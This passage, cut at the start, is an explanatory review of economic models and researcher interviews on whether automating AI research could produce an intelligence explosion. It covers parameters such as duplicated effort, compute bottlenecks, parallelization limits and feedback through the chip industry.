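| 4 | 2.5–10 times | 2–5 times | 2–5 times | "massively" faster |
| 5 | 3–10 times | 1.05 times | 1.1–1.15 times | 1.15–1.2 times |

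The scenario involves 900 times as much cognitive labour. If progress is 2 to 20 times as fast, the range in Forethought's summary, the average output elasticity is only 0.10 to 0.44. Faster thinking accounts for half of the increase in labour, in proportional terms, so the returns to 900 times as many copies at ordinary speed would probably be lower.

Forethought also gave the imaginary company extra computing power to run the copies, so they didn't use any of the computing power meant for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the gain would be smaller. The interviews took place in March 2024. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress.

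A larger study found less agreement that computing is the main limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Computing power came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in five. In ten interviews, researchers described a choice between using chips for internal research and to serve customers. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would be a reason to keep the best models for internal use.

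These counts don't measure how many of the 25 researchers consider computing a serious limit. The interviews were open-ended, so some researchers may have thought it important without mentioning it, and some who mentioned it saw it as an engineering problem that larger computers would solve. Field alone created the categories for sorting the answers. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected that having the ideas would be harder for AI. If they are right, early AI copies would speed up coding experiments more than they would improve the choice of which experiments to run.

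### A laboratory with slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) approach the question from the opposite direction, imagining a laboratory with less labour than today's. They compare three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
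|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Typical of a leading AI company | A mix, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of a year. They infer that AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. If computing power alone set the pace, SlowCorp could achieve nearly as much in a week as NormalCorp does in a year.

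The inference assumes that more labour speeds up research by about as much as less labour slows it down. In the earlier formula with equal weights, this holds when σ is 1, since a tenth of the labour makes research 3.2 times slower and ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times faster. But when σ is 0.5, the same cut makes research 5.5 times slower, while the same increase makes it only 1.8 times faster. So somebody who believes that σ is low can agree that SlowCorp would do very badly and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

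Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this objection applies to AI research, because the computing power that researchers use has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012 without any obvious point at which more of it stopped helping. They also see no reason why today's researchers would happen to work at exactly the speed beyond which more labour stops being useful. Beings who thought 50 times as slowly would be mistaken if they made the same argument about their own research.

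Readers of the post replied that the number of experiments near full size did not grow 10-million-fold, because the models grew too. Greenblatt and Lifland's side suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. Training them with a thousandth of the computing power would give up just over four years of algorithmic progress, which much faster research might soon recover. This would not work if the important methods appear only in larger models.

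Another reader objected that laboratories have adapted to their present mix of staff and chips. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models within a day. It would do better than the SlowCorp in the thought experiment, so the tenfold gap probably exaggerates the value of labour.

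The comparison makes some allowance for duplicated work. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. If λ is 0.7 for the fivefold cut and 0.3 for the 50-fold increase, each changes effective labour by a factor of about three. But Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that a lack of variety among the copies causes no serious problem, and there is little reason to expect this from today's models.

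They also assume that each copy needs only about ten H100s to work at 50 times human speed, so 200,000 copies need 2 million chips, a fifth of the company's 10 million. If each copy needed 50 chips, the copies would use the entire stock and leave none for experiments.

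## When copied researchers produce explosive growth

If copies of an AI researcher find a way to run their own model on half the chips, their laboratory can run twice as many copies, which can then look for further savings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as a loop in which better AI expands the research workforce and the larger workforce builds still better AI.

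This kind of loop does not guarantee explosive growth. Better computer chips also run the tools used to design the next chips, yet according to research cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the semiconductor industry has needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. For growth to become explosive, each improvement in AI has to add enough researchers that the next one comes sooner, despite being harder to find.

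### The condition for acceleration

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models a laboratory in which AI does all the research and the stock of chips does not grow. Software (S) covers every source of AI progress, such as algorithms and training data, except computing power. S doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when another improvement is equally useful. The number of copies (N) is therefore proportional to S.

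Research needs both copies and computing power for experiments, C:

research input = N^a × C^(1−a)

Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of S = θ × (N^a × C^(1−a))^λ / S^β

Since C is constant and N rises in proportion to S, the formula simplifies to

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λa − β)

When software doubles, the extra copies multiply its growth rate by 2^(λa), but the greater difficulty of further progress divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if the returns to research, r = λa/β, are above 1, stays the same if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

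Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for a and 0.25 for β. With these values, λa is 0.3 and r is 1.2, so each doubling of software takes 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, times as long as the one before. If that continued forever, all the doublings together would take about 29 times as long as the first, and software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which economists call a singularity.

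The table shows what happens if copies duplicate more of each other's work, so that λ is 0.4.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 1.41 times |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.71 times |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 1.26 times |

With β unchanged, the lower λ turns acceleration into a slowdown. If r stays at 1.2, as in the last row, progress still accelerates, but more gently. Keeping r fixed is more natural when its estimate comes from past progress. If past researchers got in each other's way more than we thought and still made the same progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have been rising more slowly than we thought.

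### What past progress can show

As with the economy as a whole, steady growth in the past can show the ratio of the exponents but not λ. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate r directly, dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research inputs. Their simulations draw r and λa separately, so a higher λa comes with a higher β. They say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence on λ in AI research, and estimates from other fields range from about 0.2 to 0.97.

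The evidence on r is better but still needs a lot of adjustment. Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments will stop growing | 3 |
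| Researchers will have no larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps rest on judgement. The cut from 4 to 3 is debatable even within Davidson and Houlden's own model. If computing power for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, it would account for half of past progress when a = 0.5. The cut would then have to be from 4 to 2, and the later steps would bring r down to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden cut less because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the training of the best models, and laboratories have not been able to run more of those.

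Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and r starts above 1 in about 60% of their simulations.

### When experiments hold the copies back

The exponent a is constant only if the elasticity of substitution σ between copies and experiments is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume. If computing power for experiments is fixed and σ is below 1, a falls towards zero as the number of copies grows, so r eventually falls below 1, whatever the values of λ and β. If σ is above 1, a rises towards 1, and the condition for acceleration becomes λ > β.

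If copies and experiments have equal weight at the start, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, acceleration stops at the following points.

| σ | Number of copies when acceleration stops, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 3.8 times |
| 0.9 | 21 times |
| 0.95 | 600 times |
| 1 or more | never |

If σ were 2, r would rise from 1.2 towards 2.4. Existing estimates of σ for AI research range from about zero to 2.6, so they don't show which row is right.

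Davidson and Houlden's loop starts only after cognitive labour has increased 900-fold, as in Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies per researcher each thinking 30 times as fast. If equal weights describe a laboratory before that increase, r would be slightly below 1 when the loop starts, even with a σ of 0.95. The copies would still speed up research a great deal, but the improvements they made would not make it accelerate.

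### A large jump and a weak loop

Software can't improve forever, because no program could do an expert's work on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become a million to 10 quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over research. They base this estimate partly on how efficiently people learn, and they call it massively uncertain. In their simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

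They also assume that AI researchers initially make software progress 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. By their measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so the first doubling would take 11 days.

With every input at its median, progress accelerates for only eight doublings. By then it is 16% faster than at the start, and after that it slows. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old pace. If the laboratory had stayed at its initial eightfold pace, software would have doubled 32 times. So in the median case nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump in labour, and r matters mainly because it determines how soon progress slows.

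The simulations produce more progress when r is high and the limit is far away. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and chips for the other half, so 6 years of software progress count as 3 years of AI progress. In 57% of their simulations, the laboratory makes at least 3 years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least 10. Allowing for the time needed to train a new model from scratch for each round changes the 57% figure by only one percentage point.

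*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly distinguishes fast progress from progress that feeds on itself. It defines the threshold using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. A laboratory can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and can also progress rapidly without ever passing it.

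### Thirty times the copies or thirty times the speed

In the initial jump, adding copies speeds up software progress less than making the copies think faster. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, 30 times as many copies make progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, times as fast, while copies that think 30 times as fast make it 30^0.5, or 5.5, times as fast. The penalty λ applies only to extra copies, because faster thinking doesn't add researchers who might duplicate each other's work. Both gains are far below 30 because the experiments run no faster than before.

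Together the two changes make progress 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also consider other methods, including surveys of AI researchers, which mostly give figures between 5 and 28. They chose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements. If λ were 0.2, having 30 times as many copies would make progress only 1.4 times as fast, and the combined figure would fall from 15 to about 8.

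But extra speed can cost more than it is worth. When Anthropic introduced its fast mode, customers paid six times the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. With the same exponents, 2.5 times the speed would make research 1.6 times as fast, while six times as many copies would make it 1.7 times as fast. At that price, a laboratory with fixed computing power for experiments would have done slightly better by buying more copies.

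### A limit on how many copies can work at once

All these calculations assume that λ stays the same however many copies there are. With λa at 0.3, ten billion times as many copies would make research 1,000 times as fast, and enough copies could make it arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times.

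Trammell therefore adds another input to research, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let the robot factory's engineers test many changes at once. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents also counts. A laboratory can then use only as much of its research effort as its parallelization technology can handle.

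Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two. If so, the historical record shows how progress responds to more researchers while there is still useful work for all of them, but not what happens once there isn't. The record could still rule out an explosion. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, the loop will not explode in Trammell's model either. But faster improvement is no longer enough to show that it will.

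Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual explosion happens. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

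Davidson and Houlden's medians give a rough idea of how fast the usable number of copies must grow for software progress to accelerate. Suppose a laboratory already has more copies than it can use. If the usable number doubles each time software doubles, each software doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, as before. If the usable number rises by 90% each time, each doubling takes 0.98 times as long. If it rises by 78%, all doublings take equally long, and below that they get longer. This threshold is lower when r is higher, falling to 41% at an r of 2.

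Trammell expects the limit to rise sharply when AI replaces people, since copies are easier to coordinate. Experiments would remain an obstacle, because a training run consists largely of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with another reason for λ to fall, which is that a growing population of AI researchers would probably divide up the easiest tasks first, leaving later copies with work that is harder to share.

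To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. The problem could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The experiment would have to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. A group of 1,000 agents will get further than a group of 10 and then face harder improvements, so a disappointing result would not prove that the agents got in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much such tools can raise the limit.

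*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind Trammell's article, also suggests studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If each improvement works without the others, researchers could have found them all at the same time. If they work only in combination, researchers probably had to find them one after another, and more copies would not have saved much time.

### Gains that do not come from numbers

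Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of copies. For example, doubling the efficiency of training counts as two doublings of the number of copies, because it also makes the model more capable. Tadepalli, who doubts that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one, separates the effect of more copies from the effect of greater capability and finds that each has to meet its own condition for explosive growth.

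The test for efficiency is close to Davidson and Houlden's condition. Each doubling of cumulative research must at least double the number of researchers that the same chips can replace. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research produces an average of 1.07 such doublings, dividing the growth of efficiency (0.92 a year in logarithms) by the growth of research staff (0.86).

Tasks that only people can do set a ceiling on research, however many AI copies there are. Improvements in AI capability pass the test for explosive growth if each doubling of cumulative research at least doubles that ceiling. Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks that only people can do from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In his data, the remaining human work shrinks by about 60% whenever that length doubles. His central estimate is that each doubling of research doubles the ceiling 3.45 times.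 This allows for complementarity between tasks, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. Even with σ at zero, the same inputs would give about 1.35 doublings.

Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, and it is the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. Both pass their tests in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The answer depends heavily on how one measures efficiency:

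| Measure of efficiency | Growth per year, in logarithms | Doublings per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running models with the same score on a science test | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image classifier | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Only training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

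The first measure is closest to the number of copies a laboratory can run, but it comes from a small set of models over a year and a half. None of the estimates accounts for a shortage of experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown as fast as staff and had half the weight in research, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.5 once that computing power stopped growing.

Tadepalli also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. Trammell mentions such judgement as one way AI could speed up research without adding more researchers. Another is that AI researchers would presumably not leave to start rival companies, and some growth models suggest that their staying would help technology advance. The crowding that limits the gains from copies would not limit either of these gains.

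### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to measure today's loop, in which people still do much of the research. It multiplies three effects: how strongly research improves algorithms, how strongly better algorithms improve AI, and how strongly better AI increases research. If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

The paper assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so doubling research inputs doubles efficiency. It measures AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

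The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. According to the paper, even this is too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one of the inputs to research.

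But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first 8 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the threshold would be about 7% per point, which is below the 9% average.

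The calculation therefore gives only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. In a note for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the authors describe the numbers as a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration in AI research might also stay within AI research. The paper considers the possibility that AI gets better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as making algorithms more efficient, but improves less at the rest of the economy's work. AI might even help with only some parts of AI research. If a model needs two processes and AI improves only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the cost, and the acceleration ends.

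### Feedback through other industries

Several feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even if none of them would alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research.

For example, suppose that 1% better software increases the pace of improvement by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, and that 1% better chips increase it by 0.4% in software and 0.7% in chips. Growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement increases the pace by more than 1%, so neither sector's growth could accelerate alone. But if both sectors improve by 1%, the pace increases by 1.1% in each, and growth accelerates.

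In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Trammell's objection also applies to this model if it lets any number of researchers work at once.

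Growth in chips also changes what happens when r is low. In the earlier case, where λ is 0.4 and r is 0.8, progress keeps slowing if the stock of chips is fixed. If the stock grows by 10% a year, and the laboratory uses the new chips for both copies and experiments, growth slows only until software is doubling about every 11 months. It then stays at that rate, so it is not explosive.

Growth can still become explosive if better software earns money to buy more chips. In the same example, each doubling of software would have to add only 9% to the stock of chips, but this is hard to sustain when software improves quickly. If software doubled every 11 days, the laboratory would need 16 times as many chips after a year, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.
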